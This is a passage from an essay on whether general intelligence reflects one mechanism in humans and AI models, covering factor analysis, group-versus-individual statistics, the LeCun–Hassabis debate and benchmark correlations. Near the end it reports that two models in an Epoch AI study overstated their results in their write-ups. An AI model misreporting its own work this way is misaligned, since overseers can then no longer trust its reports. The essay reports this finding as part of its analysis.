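Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *How Lumpy AI Services?* quotes several of Drexler's critics. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected a single unified system to do better at most tasks once somebody could build one, because in vision and language, networks trained as a whole had already beaten systems assembled from parts. Another objection was that it would be cheaper to merge services that need the same faculties. Hanson replied that people had once expected capitalism to end in a few giant firms for similar reasons. In practice, a firm grows only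 where doing the work itself is cheaper than buying it from others.

Events since then have mostly supported the critics. Drexler gave translation as an example of a separate service, but companies now sell a single language model that translates, writes code and answers legal questions. Hanson guessed in 2014 that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", which now looks far too slow.

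But a single model can still have many parts. DeepSeek V3, one of the models in Krakauer's sample, routes each piece of text through a few of its many expert networks, using only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. Its scores still fit the sample's general factor well enough. A strong general factor across models therefore doesn't show that each model is undivided inside, although these expert networks need not match what psychologists call abilities.

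### Differences between people and the workings of one mind

The psychologist Denny Borsboom and two colleagues set out the underlying problem in 2003, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. A factor model fitted to many people can support the claim that people with higher g tend to get higher scores, but not the claim that Ana, one person in the sample, solved a particular problem because of her g, since the data don't show how she changes over time. If somebody tested her every day for a year, her scores on different tests might rise and fall together, as they do across people, or they might follow a completely different pattern or hardly change at all.

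In 2004 Peter Molenaar described two conditions under which findings about a group also apply to each individual in it. Everyone has to follow the same process, and the averages and correlations of that process have to stay the same over time. Mathematicians call such a process ergodic. Human abilities meet neither condition, because people solve problems in different ways and children's abilities grow.

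The psychologist Ellen Hamaker has used typing as an example. Faster typists make fewer mistakes than slower ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist who speeds up will make more. Someone who knew only the correlation across people would wrongly advise a typist to reduce mistakes by typing faster.

In a 2020 study, Florian Schmiedek and colleagues checked whether the structure of mental abilities differs in this way. They had 101 young adults do nine cognitive tasks on each of 100 days, spread over about six months. The general factor was much weaker in the day-to-day changes in a person's scores than in the differences between people, and the pattern varied a lot from one person to the next.

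This is good evidence that the structure across people is a poor guide to the structure within one person. But it doesn't refute a common cause of g. A cause that stays constant in each adult, such as a genetic difference, would make people differ from one another without affecting daily variation.

Correlations alone therefore do not show that g reflects a single mechanism in people, since bonds, mutualism and process overlap can all produce them. The genetic and brain evidence seems to point to several shared causes.

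### What everybody has

An ability that everyone has to the same degree adds nothing to g. In his 2008 essay *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, gives a reason to think that most of the mind's machinery is shared in this way. He imagines a complex adaptation that needs six genes, each of which occurs independently in 10% of people. Only one person in a million would have all six, which is too few for natural selection to have much effect. A gene that depends on other genes becomes useful only once those are common, so evolution has to build complex machinery one piece at a time, out of genes that nearly everyone already has.

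On this view, people differ mostly because of small variations in one shared design. Yudkowsky has also argued that the difference in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees.

If he is right, factor analysis can hardly detect whatever lets people, but not chimpanzees, do algebra and write laws. Anyone trying to build a general machine would want to know what that is. But the argument doesn't establish whether the machinery people share is one mechanism or a thousand modules, so Hanson could accept all of it.

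### Trade-offs that a positive correlation hides

The gap between groups and individuals also matters for AI models. Here are four invented models, whose developers each had a fixed training budget to divide between coding and writing:

| Model | Budget | Coding score | Writing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| D | 200 | 120 | 80 |

The two sets of scores correlate at 0.43, close to the usual figure for human tests.

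Yet at each budget, a developer can gain a point in coding only by losing one in writing. If models C and D had budgets of 400 instead of 200, split the same way, the correlation would rise to 0.74, but the trade-off would not change. Someone who took the correlation as a sign of shared ability would expect extra coding practice to improve writing, but at a fixed budget it makes writing worse.

Real models may not face a trade-off like this. Training on one subject has sometimes improved performance on others and sometimes harmed it. But benchmark correlations, however high, can't show whether the trade-off exists, because they mix differences in budget with differences in how developers spend it.

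### From people to machines

Alexander mentions that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test. Suppose Kasparov was a one-in-a-billion chess player, which would put him about six standard deviations above average. If chess skill and IQ have a correlation of r, the best guess for his IQ is

100 + 15 × 6 × r.

A correlation of 0.39 gives 135. One player can't establish that figure, but this kind of calculation is reasonable for a person.

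For Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, the formula gives an IQ of at least 135, even though the machine couldn't read the questions on an IQ test. The formula doesn't carry over because its correlation was measured in people, in whom health, schooling and genes can affect chess and other skills together, and none of these affected Deep Blue.

Language models are a less extreme case, because they can take the tests and their scores correlate. But these correlations come from things like computing power, training text and company budgets. Two populations can have similar correlations for different reasons, so discovering the cause of g in people would not establish its cause in models. Even if mutualism turned out to be right about children, researchers would still have to train a model on law to find out whether its mathematics improved. Likewise, the strong general factor in benchmark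 scores does not support Spearman's theory of human intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea of ranking minds on a single scale. They expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some areas with errors that few people would make, and they call this "strange intelligence". In their view, a high IQ score can't justify assumptions about what a machine will do outside that kind of test. They also argue that a silly mistake doesn't prove a system lacks general intelligence. People can't work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, but we still consider them generally intelligent.

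They rely partly on Gardner for their claim that general intelligence may not be a real phenomenon even in people. His work is weak support, since most of the intelligences he proposed turned out to correlate with one another. Their argument about machines doesn't depend on his work, because it would hold even if human g had a single cause.

Human psychology can still be useful for studying AI. The ADeLe scales drew on it and successfully predicted models' results, which is a better reason to use them than any resemblance between human and machine minds.

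### LeCun and Hassabis on whether general intelligence exists

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI disagreed in public about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that it was "complete BS". He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. His example was chess, which he said people are bad at because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

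Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but said that brains, like the large models behind today's AI, are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. He also thought it more remarkable that people had invented chess and 747s with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

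LeCun answered at greater length in a paper he co-wrote, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026). He and his colleagues argue that people, with limited time, memory and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that we feel general because we can't see our own blind spots. They even deny that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest player in history, is objectively good at chess, since ordinary computers now play far better.

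Each side chose a standard that almost guarantees its answer. A home computer from 1985 with unlimited time and memory would also count as general in Hassabis's sense, so that sense doesn't distinguish intelligent systems from others.

The sliver argument has the opposite fault. Ten yes-or-no inputs give 1,024 possible cases, and there are about 10^308 ways to assign a yes or no answer to each case. Nearly all of these assignments are random lists with no pattern to discover, so failing to master them is hardly a limitation.

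Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which concerns averages over all possible problems. Suppose a program is given the binary digits 1, 1 and has to predict the next one. If every sequence is equally likely, the next digit is 1 half the time, and no method can beat guessing. A successful learner must therefore assume something about the world. But the assumption can be very broad, for example that past patterns will probably continue, so the theorem doesn't imply that good systems must be narrow.

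They also argue, more practically, that tasks compete for a network's limited capacity, so a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will probably predict the structures less well than a specialist. They accept that learning one task can instead help with another when the two share structure. Experiments are needed to find out how much structure useful tasks share.

Goldfeder and colleagues would judge AI by how fast it learns useful new skills, including ones people don't have. This is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, as they acknowledge, and Hassabis also treated the ability to learn as central. Much of the disagreement is about whether "general" is the right word for this ability. Hassabis and LeCun had similar views of the AI of the time. In January 2026 Hassabis said that existing systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and Fortune (2026) reported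 that both men doubted language models would lead to it.

Neither LeCun nor Hassabis relied on g, and the positive manifold wouldn't have helped either of them. LeCun can accept that people's test scores correlate and still call the human species specialised. Hassabis was talking about what nearly every human brain can learn, which g doesn't measure.

### From benchmarks to untested tasks

High correlations between benchmarks allow some predictions, as Zhu found with the work benchmarks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore overstate their case if they mean that a good score on one kind of task is no evidence of how well a system will do on another.

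Predictions about a new kind of task are riskier, because two tasks that each correlate with a third may not correlate with each other. If benchmarks A and B correlate at 0.8, and B correlates at 0.5 with task C, the correlation between A and C could be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92. People who build benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to grade and that separate current models, while much valuable work, such as choosing which research question to pursue, is hard to grade.

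In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that people who have one skill often have similar skills, but that this pattern doesn't hold for AI. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

AI's record in late 2026 is uneven. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson (2026) describes them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

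On 4 December, OpenAI published an internal model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology (GeekRadar, 2026: *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*).

Less than two months earlier, Epoch AI had asked two models to invent a way of training AI as good as a recent human method they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reports that the models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even though they already knew of it.

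This contrast doesn't show that any one system is so uneven in its abilities, because different models did the proofs and the training research. It may also exaggerate the difference, since the famous proofs are successes picked out afterwards from an unknown number of attempts, while Epoch AI's models had to match a human method already known to work. Most human attempts to improve training probably fail too.

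A brilliant person might show a similar gap. Suppose mathematical talent and talent for AI research correlate at 0.5 among people. A mathematician six standard deviations above average would then be expected to be three above average in AI research. That is better than 99.8% of people, but far below the best in the field.

Still, the contrast is a reason not to treat a proof of a famous theorem as evidence that a model can do any other kind of research. It may matter a great deal that a computer can check a proof line by line, whereas testing a new training method takes slow and expensive experiments. A fairer comparison would give the same model both kinds of problem, chosen in advance, and count its failures as well as its successes.
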